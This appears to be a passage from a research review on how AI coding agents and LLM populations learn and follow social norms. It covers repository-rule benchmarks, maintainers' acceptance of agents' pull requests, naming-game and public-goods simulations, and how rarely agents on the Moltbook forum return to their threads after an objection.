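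They also didn't test the written and inferred norms separately. Compliance improved mainly on contribution norms, which projects often write down, as Jinja does with its changelog rule. It hardly changed on norms about the code's behaviour, such as Tiktoken's safeguard, although there was little room for improvement there. The experiment is good evidence that collecting a project's norms helps an agent follow them, but much weaker evidence that inferring unwritten norms helps.

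The models' code also worked more often with RepoNorm. The share of tasks on which it passed every functional test rose from 59.5% to 68.6% for DeepSeek, from 44.6% to 52.1% for Qwen and from 30.6% to 36.4% for Gemini. None of these gains was statistically significant. DeepSeek's came closest, with a *p* value of 0.052 before correction for 12 comparisons and 0.575 after. All three models improved, so the effect may be real. However, they attempted the same tasks, and general documentation produced similar gains for two of them.

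Agents rarely wrote working code that also followed every applicable norm. DeepSeek did so on four of the 121 tasks without RepoNorm and on ten with it. These counts can be low even when compliance with individual norms is much higher, because a task has about 8.5 applicable norms on average. An agent that followed each norm with a probability of 73%, independently of the others, would follow all of them on about 7% of tasks.

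### Norms that projects write down for agents

Many projects now write instructions for agents, usually in a file named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. CLAUDE.md is named after Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) counted these files in October 2026 across 22,854 active GitHub projects with at least 1,000 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. Of these projects, 6,006 (26.3%) had at least one of the two files in their main folder. Among the 89 projects with over 100,000 stars, 59.6% did.

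The typical set of instructions has 818 words, and nearly all sets (98.2%) contain at least one rule. Many sets have rules on code conventions (74.4%), building or releasing the software (72.6%), the agent's own workflow and conduct (67.3%), documentation (61.7%) and testing (60.2%). About half have a rule about checking work before declaring it done. The percentages are rough because a language model assigned these topics, and Zarzycki's own reading of 60 statements matched the models' choice of topic area only 43–50% of the time.

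Projects disagree about whether to credit an agent for its work. Among files with rules on commit messages, the notes saved with each change, 7.4% prohibit crediting an AI and 3.5% require it. For pull request descriptions, more files require disclosure (5.7%) than prohibit it (1.9%). An agent that learned one project's rule and applied it to another project would sometimes break the second project's rule.

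Once a project has written a norm down, an agent can learn it without inferring anything. A test that uses such a norm measures whether the agent finds, reads and follows it. To test inference in a real repository, researchers would have to hide the written instructions or choose norms that appear in none of them. There should be many unwritten norms, since almost three quarters of these popular projects have neither file, and 818 words can't cover everything a maintainer might object to.

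Inference also helps agents apply the written rules. Zarzycki found that 74% of the instructions come without a reason. An agent that reads only "don't add dependencies" has to guess whether the rule covers a small testing tool that users never install.

The files may also misstate a project's norms. About 16% of the instruction sets show signs that someone used a command that has an agent draft the file, and 17.7% first appeared in a change signed by an AI. Some of their rules could therefore be a model's guesses about what the maintainers want. People or agents later edited 81.8% of the sets, which may have corrected some wrong guesses.

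### Written norms that agents still break

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents follow written norms. Its benchmark, SWE-CC, contains 823 mandatory rules from the documentation of 12 projects, with a program to check each one. Matplotlib, a charting library, has the most rules, with 167. Its maintainers had a public dispute with an agent over a rejected pull request.

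Most of these norms are specific to one project. Only 12 of the 823 rules closely resemble a rule in another project, though the comparison relied on shared words and would miss the same rule worded differently. Some rules contradict each other. For example, Django requires an issue number in commit messages and Flask prohibits one, so a programmer who knew Django well could easily break Flask's rules.

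Four models worked on 500 tasks. The prompt told them where to find the project's rules and asked them to read those rules first. They broke 43.1% of the rules that applied. The agent tried to fetch the rules in only 28.9% of runs and obtained any of the text in only 12.6%, partly because of technical problems such as output limits. With OpenHands, one of the two programs that ran the agents, GPT-5.6 Luna tried in 75.6% of runs, but Gemini 3.7 Flash tried in only 2.8%.

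Dang and colleagues then put all of a project's rules into one file on the agent's machine. Agents opened it in 91.6% of runs, but average compliance rose by only 8.75 percentage points, to about 66%. The effect depended on the kind of rule, as the averages for OpenHands show.

| Rules about | Agent has to fetch them | Agent has them in a file |
|---|---|---|
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
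| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Commits | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull-request descriptions and release notes | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |

The file added little on programming style, probably because models had already learned the usual style in training. It removed most of the failures on commit rules, which are more arbitrary. The results for rules about AI-assisted contributions are the hardest to explain. Agents often left out a required disclosure of AI use even when they had the rule, so a failure to infer the norm can't be the whole problem.

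GPT-5.6 Sol did much better in NormGym once it was given the norm, but it had only one to remember. About 23 rules applied in a typical SWE-CC run, and the agent had to pick them out of a longer list. Two reviewers accepted 87.2% of the SWE-CC checking programs they examined, so some of the recorded breaches probably did not happen. This makes the exact rate of 43.1% uncertain, but it affects the difference between the two conditions less, because the same programs scored both.

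### How often maintainers accept agents' work

A benchmark can count broken norms, but it doesn't show whether maintainers mind them. Maintainers' decisions on real pull requests are better evidence. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset of pull requests from projects with at least 100 stars and excluded pull requests that were still open.

| Author | Pull requests | Accepted |
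|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 20,993 | 85.8% |
| Cursor | 1,347 | 74.6% |
| Claude Code | 380 | 71.3% |
| Devin | 4,673 | 55.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3,891 | 55.0% |
| People | 6,149 | 82.6% |

Together, the five agents had about 77% of their pull requests accepted. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports 71.48% from the same dataset, mainly because it also counts open pull requests as not merged. Acceptance is lower for some kinds of work. According to *VeeReview* (2026), another study of this dataset found that developers rejected 46.41% of agents' fixes. Differences in acceptance rates do not rank the agents fairly, since people use them for different tasks.

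### Broken norms or faulty code

Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still available.

| Main reason for rejection | Number | Share of the 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed build or test | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other | 35 | 6% |

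Faulty code accounts for 133 of these rejections (24%), counting every failed build or test. Only about 30 (5%) clearly concern a project's norms or aims, including the unwanted features, four licensing problems and two changes sent to the wrong branch (the wrong working copy of the project). The true number could be higher, because many projects use automatic checks to enforce style as well as to find bugs, so a pull request that failed over its formatting might be counted as faulty code.

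Nakashima and colleagues found a different balance between norms and faulty code. They examined 545 rejected pull requests by agents, and 109 by people for comparison. Of the agents' rejected pull requests, 4.2% were turned down because they were too large, were in the wrong place, didn't serve the project's interests or contained AI-written code that a maintainer didn't trust. Only 2.0% were turned down for bugs or poor design. But their list has no category for failed automatic checks, the largest group of code problems in the other study. The balance therefore depends heavily on how researchers sort the cases.

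Other studies differ on why agents' pull requests are rejected. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) examined 92 rejected pull requests by Claude Code and found that the most common reasons were changes in the project and the complexity of the proposal. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), which covers 306 fixes, the largest group were no longer relevant, usually because nobody had worked on them for a long time (17.3%) or something else had replaced them (5.9%). By contrast, *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Hindi and colleagues, who found that the main problem among rejections with review comments was code that didn't work properly.

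All these counts miss much of the evidence, because maintainers often don't explain a rejection. Nakashima and colleagues found no stated reason for 69.0% of rejected agent pull requests and 62.4% of rejected human ones. For pull requests about security, *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) puts the figure at 38.8%. Some of these unexplained rejections may be sanctions for broken norms, but others aren't, because some authors close their own pull requests the same day they open them, and Devin closes its own after a week without activity.

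METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) avoids this problem because the reviewers had to give a reason. METR, which evaluates AI systems, paid four maintainers from three projects to review 296 patches by five models, without telling them whether a person or an AI had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the patches that had passed the automatic tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. METR made that adjustment because the maintainers accepted only 68% of human patches that these projects had already merged.

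The maintainers often objected to working code because of its quality. METR's category for these objections includes both departures from a project's standards and code that is too long, so it's unclear how many concerned norms. The models date from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to criticism. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems.

Some maintainers object to agents' contributions as a class. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that maintainers had labelled "slop" (low-quality AI output) or something similar. They found 1,786 in 76 repositories. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 335 in July 2026, though some of this growth may be because more maintainers began using the label. Two repositories supplied 42% of the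 cases, and one of them is Click, the source of 27 RepoNormBench tasks.

Maintainers gave no reason in most of these cases either. When they did, the reasons ranged from failed builds to "looks AI to me". Contributors had disclosed their use of AI in only 14% of cases. An agent could add the changelog entry, match the project's style and still have its pull request closed because a maintainer recognised it as an agent's work.

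## Simulated populations that form norms of their own

The newcomers in NormGym and the agents that contribute to software projects join groups that already have norms. Researchers have also built groups made up entirely of language models, with no norms at the start. These simulations can show whether the agents come to agree on norms without being told to, and whether they will give something up to enforce them.

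### The naming game

The naming game is a standard model of how people arrive at a shared word without anyone choosing it for them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had language models play it in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. *Science Advances* published the study in 2025.

A typical group has 24 agents, all running on the same model. At each step, a program picks two of them at random, and each chooses a "name" from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt gives it the goal of maximising its own score and lists both players' choices and points from its last five meetings. The prompt describes a game between two players and never mentions a group, so agents have no reason to aim for general agreement and cannot see how popular a name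 is.

Groups running on Llama 3, Llama 3.1 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet settled on a single letter by round 15 of play across the population. Groups running on the older Llama 2 also did, but took longer. Llama 3 groups of 200 agents also agreed on a letter, at a similar speed, and so did groups that could choose from the whole alphabet.

### A few rounds of play

The simplest version has two names, Q and M. Flint Ashery and colleagues recorded how often Llama 3.1 chose each one after different histories. With no history, it chose M 50.8% of the time. After one meeting, it chose the same name again 99.4% of the time if the names had matched, and switched to its partner's name 97.3% of the time if they hadn't.

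Here is an invented sequence for four agents, with the model's measured probabilities in the last column.

| Agent | First meeting | Second meeting | Likeliest choice in the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, with agent 2 | M, with agent 3 | M (100%) |
| 2 | M, with agent 1 | Q, with agent 4 | M (85%) |
| 3 | M, with agent 4 | M, with agent 1 | M (99.9%) |
| 4 | M, with agent 3 | M, with agent 2 | Q (84%) |

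Agent 1 starts with the name Q and agent 2 with a different name, so they don't match and each takes the other's name. Agent 1 then matches agent 3, but agent 2, now using Q, doesn't match agent 4. Those two will probably swap as well, which would pass the single Q to agent 4. If agents always kept a name after a match and swapped after a mismatch, the number of agents using each name would never change, so a divided group would never settle on one name.

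Agreement therefore depends on exceptions to this pattern. Agent 4 has matched on M before and has a 16% chance of keeping M despite its latest failure. There is about a 13% chance that it does and that agent 2 returns to M as expected, which would leave all four agents using M. The group is about as likely to end up with a second Q, but agreement is much harder to leave than to reach, because once everybody uses M, no mismatches remain to make anyone switch.

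### A bias that single agents lack

Llama 3.1 agents were also more likely to depart from copying their latest partner when that meant choosing M. After failing with Q and then with M, an agent that copies its latest partner should go back to Q, but the agents chose M 55% of the time. After failing with M and then with Q, they went back to M 85% of the time, as copying would predict. By the third meeting, agents chose M 56% of the time overall, although their first choices had been almost evenly split.

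This small difference accumulates as agents meet others who already prefer M.

| Model | First choices that were M | Groups that settled on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 |

(The supplement's raw counts for Llama 2 add up to 9,100 instead of the stated 10,000, apparently because of a misprint.)

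Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias. It matters for testing because nobody would have predicted from a single Llama 3 agent's first choices that M would win every time. Training a model to be an assistant doesn't seem to cause the bias. A version of Llama 3.1 without that training was almost neutral between two random strings at first, but by the second meeting it chose one of them 63% of the time.

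The evidence is weaker for some models and names. If Claude groups had no bias, a split at least as uneven as 26 to 14 would still happen 8% of the time. Of 40 Llama 3 groups choosing between F and J, 24 settled on F, and a split at least that uneven would happen by chance 27% of the time. The researchers also count this preference for F as a collective bias, but it may not be one.

### How many agents it takes to overturn a convention

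In another experiment, a few committed agents used the other name at every meeting after the whole group had agreed on one. The table shows how many committed agents were needed to get everyone else to switch to that other name.

| Model | Group size | To overturn M | To overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
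| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

The favoured name, M, was usually harder to replace. Llama 3.1 groups that started with agreement on Q abandoned it even without any committed agents. Llama 2 groups gave up M only when a two-thirds majority of members was committed to Q.

According to Flint Ashery and colleagues, theoretical models put the tipping point between 10% and 40% of the population, and controlled experiments with people support a figure of 25%. Only three of the eight thresholds in the table fall within the theoretical range. Groups of agents have a tipping point, as groups of people do, but its size depends on the language model and the name. The Llama 3 agents remembered three meetings instead of five, so the language models aren't exactly comparable.

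### Whether the models already knew the game

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may have agreed because they had learned from published research that players in such games reach agreement. They showed 14 models the rules, ten times each, and asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what the best move was after players' choices matched, and how the game would end. Most models identified it as a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and answered that a successful choice should be repeated. Many also predicted that the players would converge.

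Their other objection is that the simulation's code makes an agent drop every name except the last one that matched, which would make agreement trivial. According to the published description of the study, however, this rule belongs to the theoretical model with which the researchers compared the agents, and the agents' prompt lists every name each time. The measured choices fit that description, because the agents occasionally chose a different name after a match.

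*Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) responds that the pruning rule is a standard part of the naming game and that agreement between two agents doesn't by itself produce agreement in a group. To address the point about training data, the researchers asked several models whether the game involved one opponent or a whole population. The models always answered that it had two players. An agent that expects a single partner should keep its first successful name, and if all agents did so, different pairs would keep different names and the group would never agree.

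This reply makes a strong argument about the collective bias. Llama 3.1 may have learned from the research literature that players converge, but it can't have learned there to prefer M to Q, or to drop Q after the whole group had adopted it. The reply's argument about committed minorities is weaker. Flint Ashery and colleagues argue that models following the textbook strategy would have kept the established name. But the strategy Barrie and Törnberg asked about covers what to do after a match, and committed agents cause mismatches. A model could have learned in training both to repeat a success and to copy its partner after a failure.

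Agents can also reach agreement without understanding social life. In the theoretical model, agents follow a fixed rule for adding and dropping words, and their groups converge in much the same way as the language models did. The naming game is therefore better evidence of what the models' habits lead to than of whether the models understand conventions.

### Agreement without enforcement

In the naming game, both agents automatically lose 50 points when their names don't match, even if one of them used the established name. No member of the group imposes this loss, so it only resembles a sanction. Agents can't refuse to play with someone, complain about a choice or take points from an agent that failed to match somebody else.

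Agents in this game can therefore form a convention, but not a norm that the group enforces. They have no information that they belong to a group, so they can't take into account what it requires of them.

*Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) lists four separate abilities that a model-based agent would need: discovering a norm, reasoning about it, conforming to it and enforcing it by punishment. The naming game tests whether agents adjust to one another, which is closest to conforming. Studying enforcement requires a simulation whose members can react to each other's behaviour.

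### Several chieftains and one authority

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) describes an early simulation of this kind, set in an invented farming village called Skymeadow. The background agents follow a fixed program, so only the newcomer, which runs on GPT-4, has to learn. Its instructions are to "be a good citizen". At the start of each step, one or more chieftains announce which fruit everyone should harvest. The villagers may follow one chieftain or none, and they criticise anyone who does otherwise.

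The newcomer has to find out whose announcements the group follows. Newcomers to many real groups face the same problem, for example on a forum whose members ignore the official rules page. A single recognised authority can supply the shared classification that Hadfield and Weingast's theory requires, and update it when circumstances change.

One version of the newcomer has a "normative module". For each possible action, the module prompts GPT-4 to judge whether the community would criticise it and whether each chieftain would. It then lowers the weight it gives to chieftains whose views don't match the community's. If each mismatch halved a chieftain's weight, an ignored chieftain would have an eighth of its original weight after three mismatches, while the one the villagers follow would still have all of it.

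The first experiment had one chieftain, whom all the villagers ignored. The newcomer without the module kept harvesting much of what the chieftain recommended, even though the others criticised it. The newcomer with the module almost completely stopped doing this once there were five villagers, but it was still misled when there was only one. The second experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers followed one of them. The newcomer with the module harvested the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every version, while the one without it often failed to settle on that fruit.

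Each version had only three trials, and measurement began after the newcomer's behaviour had settled, which usually happened within four to eight steps. The criticism could also give a lot away. In one example, a villager is rebuked for disobeying "Chieftain Ophilia's guidance", from which the newcomer could learn both what was wrong and whom to obey. In Wynn and colleagues' debates, by contrast, the background agents answered breaches only with "No response".

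It is also unclear whether the newcomer learned to follow the chieftain, Ophilia, or just to harvest what its neighbours harvested. In the published sample of dialogue, she asks for apples both times. If she had switched to plums, a newcomer that recognised her authority could have switched at once, while one that copied its neighbours would have had to wait until they switched.

### Paying to punish

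In Skymeadow, agents lose nothing by criticizing others. Enforcement in real groups usually takes some effort, and members may prefer to leave it to others. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would pay to enforce norms, adapting an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues ran with people in 2006.

Seven agents, all running on the same model, play 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chooses between a group that allows sanctions and one that doesn't. It then receives 20 tokens and decides how many to put into its group's common pool. The pool grows by 60%, and the members share it equally, including those who gave nothing.

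If all seven agents join the same group, a contributed token returns only 0.23 tokens (1.6/7) to its owner, although it adds 0.6 to the group's total. If six agents contribute everything and the seventh contributes nothing, the seventh ends this stage with 47.4 tokens, compared with the 32 it would have had by contributing everything too. It gains 15.4 tokens by free-riding, or taking a share without contributing.

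Members of the group with sanctions can spend up to 20 more tokens rewarding or punishing one another. Each token spent on a reward gives the recipient one token, and each token spent on punishment takes away three. If each of the six contributors spends one token punishing the free-rider, the free-rider loses 18 tokens, which cancels its gain from free-riding. But each contributor would be better off leaving the punishment to the others, so agents can also free-ride on enforcement.

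The agents can't talk to each other. They see everyone's past choices, but the players' labels change every round, so no agent can build up a reputation. The prompt gives the agents the rules but not a goal.

| Players | Average contribution, out of 20 | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward | Free-riders (gave 5 or less) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 | not reported |
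| Llama 3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high setting | 12.6 | 70.5% | 0.88 | 29.5% |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 | 0% |
| o3-mini, low setting | 9.3 | 42.9% | 0.22 | 7.2% |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 0.08 | 51.4% |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 | 69.3% |

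Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, often fail to sustain cooperation, whereas traditional models succeed. Their evidence is good for o1-mini, whose contributions fell over time to zero, but weaker for reasoning models in general. At its medium setting, o3-mini had no free-riders and always chose the group with sanctions. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini's high setting come from a single run each, while the other models had five. The reasoning models tested, versions of o1 and o3-mini, all came from OpenAI, and the experiments took place in early 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

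The free-riders' stated reasons suggest that Barrie and Törnberg's objection applies more strongly here than to the naming game. The textbook answer to this game is that a selfish player should contribute nothing. Agents in the groups where cooperation declined were 32 percentage points more likely than those in the cooperative groups to appeal to this kind of game theory. With no other goal in the prompt, o1-mini may have treated the game as an exercise and given the standard solution. However, o1-mini still defected, and Llama 3.3 still cooperated, when the researchers varied the game's parameters and presented it as a story.

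People punished more often than they rewarded, and every model did the opposite. This is partly because of who was in the groups, since a group without free-riders has little to punish. The ratio of punishments to rewards also doesn't show how often agents used either. Rewards only move tokens between members, while each punishment destroys four, one from the punisher and three from the target. Llama 3.3's contributions should have earned each agent about 51.2 tokens per round, but the average was 46.8. The missing 4.4 tokens imply roughly one punishment per agent per round. At 0.06 punishments per reward, each agent would also have given about 18 rewards per round, close to its whole budget.

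If almost every member receives rewards from the others, an observer can learn little from the rewards about what the group requires. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues question whether the models understand deterrence or just favour positive interactions. A researcher could test this by putting a programmed free-rider into a group of Llama agents and checking whether they stop rewarding it.

### Repeating a human experiment on fairness

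Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues compare their agents with people who played a similar game, but an agent's version of an experiment always differs from the human one. For example, people in a discussion can interrupt one another, while agents may have to speak in fixed turns. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for recording these differences. It identifies four choices researchers have to make: which model replaces the human mind, what persona and private information each agent gets, how agents talk to one another, and how the experiment's procedure is presented to them.

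They tried the method on an experiment by Frohlich and Oppenheimer, who had asked groups of people to agree on a principle for dividing income. Participants chose before they knew which income class they would belong to, and the principle they chose determined their pay. The philosopher John Rawls called this ignorance a "veil" and used it to argue about which principles are fair.

Groups of agents and groups of people both favoured the principle of maximising total income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off, but the agents' decisions were much more concentrated on it. The results also changed significantly with the model and with the language of the personas' descriptions.

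The agreement on a favourite principle is weak evidence that agents reason about fairness as people do, since they may have been trained on Rawls and the experiments that followed. The sensitivity to language is more informative, because translating a description doesn't change what is fair. A result that changes with the translation therefore partly reflects the model's training. A researcher who used only one model and one language could not have noticed this.

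The higher concentration may arise because agents that share a model start from similar views. Seven copies of a model are more like one person answering seven times than like seven different people. Similar starting views would make agreement easier in any simulated group of copies, including those in the naming game.

### From simulated groups to human ones

These simulations are most useful for finding effects that a test of a single agent would miss. The naming game revealed the collective bias, and the game with sanctions showed that models that contribute similar amounts can differ in whether they choose a group that punishes. Researchers can rerun the simulations dozens of times and change one condition at a time, which is rarely possible with people.

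These simulations are much weaker evidence about whether an agent could join a human group and learn its norms. The naming game's agents receive a score after every meeting, while people in a chat may say nothing or take offense without explaining why. The agents can also settle on any name the others will adopt, whereas a newcomer to an established group has to find the norm its members already enforce. Finally, an agent may reach agreement with copies of itself because they share its habits, which human members won't.

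The results on committed minorities suggest that agents could also change the group. An assistant that always replies in the same manner, as several models did in LoSoNA, acts like a committed agent even if nobody designed it that way. If five such assistants joined a chat with 19 people, they would make up 21% of the group, which is enough to overturn a convention among Claude agents and close to the 25% threshold found in experiments with people. The people might still keep their convention, since they can mute an assistant or tell it to stop, which players of the naming game can't do. Flint Ashery and colleagues propose studying mixed groups of people and models next, and such a study could measure how far each side moves towards the other.

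## Moltbook and what agents do when another member objects

The agents in simulated groups follow rules that researchers wrote for them, and they often all run on the same model. Moltbook's agents belong to many different people. It is a public forum much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities called submolts, but AI agents do the posting and humans are only supposed to watch. Matt Schlicht programmed it, according to *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026), and it opened in late January 2026. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 184,000 accounts had written 3.3 million posts and 17.7 million comments by the end of July.

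Moltbook mainly serves agents that run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that keeps an agent running on its owner's computer. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) reports that such an agent regularly fetches a checklist from Moltbook's server and works through it, for example by reading the feed, commenting on a post or writing a new one. Moltbook shortened the interval between fetches from a few hours to 30 minutes on February 5.

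### Objections, returns and repairs

Suppose an agent gives away the ending of a novel in a book forum, and another member replies, "We don't post spoilers here." If the agent then hides the ending, later readers see that the forum has this norm and that members act on it. If it argues that the novel is a century old, they may learn where the norm stops. If it never comes back, they see only one member's opinion, and the agent misses the sanction. An agent that never reads replies to its posts therefore fails at the first step of normative competence, before it has anything to infer a norm from.

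In 2026, researchers compared five submolts with five subreddits on similar subjects, such as Moltbook's philosophy community with r/philosophy, to measure how often members return to a discussion after another member objects. The Moltbook comments date from January 28 to February 17, 2026, and the Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021. The researchers searched for objections, which they call challenges, using phrases such as "source?", "disagree" and "not allowed". They then checked whether anyone answered, whether the challenged author returned, and whether that author made a repair, meaning a concession, correction or clarification. Their first search for repairs also used phrases, such as "my mistake" and "fair point".

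| Average of the five communities | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Comments that answer another comment | 6.4% | 66.3% |
| Challenges that anyone answers | 1.8% | 58.8% |
| Challenges after which the challenged author returns | 1.2% | 40.9% |
| Challenges that the author answers directly with a repair phrase | 0.0% | 2.6% |

Moltbook's philosophy community had 22,009 comments, of which 1,520 answered another comment and the rest answered a post. Of those 1,520 replies, 171 matched the word list for challenges. The original author followed up on only two of the challenges, and neither follow-up contained a repair phrase.

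The lack of repairs on Moltbook is very weak evidence that agents are bad at making them. On r/philosophy, 65.8% of challenges received an answer and 4.0% received a direct repair, so about 6% of answered challenges were repaired. At that rate, the two follow-ups on Moltbook would produce 0.12 repairs on average. Repairs are missing almost entirely because authors rarely return after a challenge.

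These 171 challenges are all replies to other comments, so they leave out objections to a post itself. Zerhoudi and colleagues cover that gap with data on 519,297 Moltbook threads that had at least one comment. The original poster never commented in 91.4% of them. They summarize earlier research as showing that Reddit posters take part in roughly 30–40% of their own threads.

### Other ways of counting repairs

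Searching for a fixed list of phrases misses repairs that are worded differently. The researchers therefore had two LLM judges, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, read each of 1,005 Moltbook challenges and everything posted below it, along with 500 challenges from Reddit.

| How a repair was counted | Moltbook | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Repair phrase anywhere below the challenge | 0.35% | 12.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 22.2% |
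| GPT-5.4 | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.4, counting only repairs by the challenged author in a continuing exchange | 0.4% | 34.4% |

GPT-5.4's 47.4% repair rate for Reddit is probably too high. A repair requires an answer, and only 38.8% of challenges received one in the subreddits' first six months. The researchers say the sample comes from the subreddits' early period, though it may extend beyond those six months. Claude's lower figure seems safer, and it still makes repairs about 15 times as common on Reddit as on Moltbook.

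A human annotator also read 55 Moltbook challenges, selected with a stricter word list, and found repairs in four. GPT-5.4 found repairs in three of the same 55, and Claude in two. This supports the judges' low figures for Moltbook but not their figures for Reddit, where the two judges disagreed on more than a quarter of the sample and no human checked them in this way.

The word list for challenges is also much less precise on agents' text. GPT-5.4 confirmed 66% of the flagged Reddit comments that it reread, but only 22% of those from Moltbook. At that rate, about 38 of the 171 comments flagged as challenges in the philosophy community would be real. Even the published example is doubtful, because the agent's sentence, "Stop trying to compress values into clean rules", sounds more like advice to AI developers than an objection to the previous comment.

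Comments wrongly counted as challenges could make agents look unresponsive, because they don't call for an answer. The correction most favorable to the agents, which assumes that every return followed a real challenge, raises Moltbook's return rate from 1.2% to 5.5% (1.2/0.22), still far below Reddit's uncorrected 40.9%.

The share of the gap that concerns norms is harder to estimate. The researchers matched each Reddit challenge with an ordinary reply at a similar depth in the same thread. Authors returned after 43.5% of the challenges in this sample and 37.4% of the ordinary replies. An objection therefore made people only about six percentage points more likely to return, and most of the difference between the forums is that people on Reddit hold conversations while agents on Moltbook mostly don't. Many of the challenges also dispute a fact or ask for a source rather than object to anyone's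 conduct.

### What agents do when they can see the criticism

Some Moltbook agents made repairs when they returned. In a sample of 100 challenges from the stricter list, only nine had any later comment, but GPT-5.4 found a repair in five of them. The researchers then ran a controlled experiment with four models to test this ability on more than nine cases.

Each model received a claim it had supposedly posted and wrote a reply. The researchers varied whether the model could see the text of a challenge to that claim and whether a message notified it that another user had replied. They also varied whether the prompt suggested a longer exchange, but this made little difference. They used five claims, ten personas and three randomness settings, and collected 48,000 replies. The table gives the share of replies that contained a repair phrase, averaged over the three randomness settings.

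| Model | Challenge visible | Challenge hidden | Notified | Not notified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 41.0% | 7.8% | 26.4% | 22.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.6% | 31.5% | 63.3% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0% | 10.9% | 27.5% | 32.4% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.2% | 42.0% | 55.8% | 38.5% |

Seeing the challenge helped every model. When GPT-5.4 saw a friendly comment of the same length instead, it used repair phrases in only 7.3% of replies, so the effect doesn't come from the extra text. A notification helped three of the models and slightly hurt Llama.

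For GPT-5.4, a notification alone achieved little. With the challenge hidden and no notification, it used a repair phrase in about 3% of replies. Working back from the averages in the table, a notification without the text brings this to about 13%, while the text without a notification brings it to about 42%. (This estimate ignores the small effect of suggesting a longer exchange.)

The measure has a weakness because its list of repair phrases includes "sorry" and "thanks for", which a polite model may write in any reply. gpt-oss used repair phrases in 42.0% of replies without seeing any criticism. It could not have been responding to criticism in those replies, so the difference between the visible and hidden conditions is more informative than either figure alone.

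The experiment also made every model reply, so it can't show whether an agent would have come back on its own. The researchers compare GPT-5.4's 3% with the absence of direct repairs on Moltbook and suggest that something besides visibility and notification must explain the remaining gap. But the 3% is a share of replies, while the Moltbook figure is a share of challenges, most of which never received a reply. If authors return after 1.2% of challenges and make a repair in 41% of those returns, repairs follow 0.5% of challenges. That is close to the 0.35% found with the word list anywhere below a challenge. The low return rate could therefore explain nearly all of the gap, although nobody knows which models the agents on Moltbook were using.

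### Adding the missing step to the checklist

If agents can repair but don't return, part of the reason may be how OpenClaw connects them to the forum. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies of Moltbook's checklist and found that it had no step for checking replies to one's own posts until about March 1, after the comparison with Reddit had ended. An agent that followed the earlier checklist exactly could keep reading new posts without seeing an objection to its own.

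The March version of the checklist made replying to activity on one's own posts the first priority. If the missing step had been the main problem, more authors should have returned to their threads. Instead, the share of threads in which the author took part went from 13.1% to 12.7%. The new checklist also discouraged posting merely because time had passed, and posts per day fell by 48%, which shows that agents did receive it.

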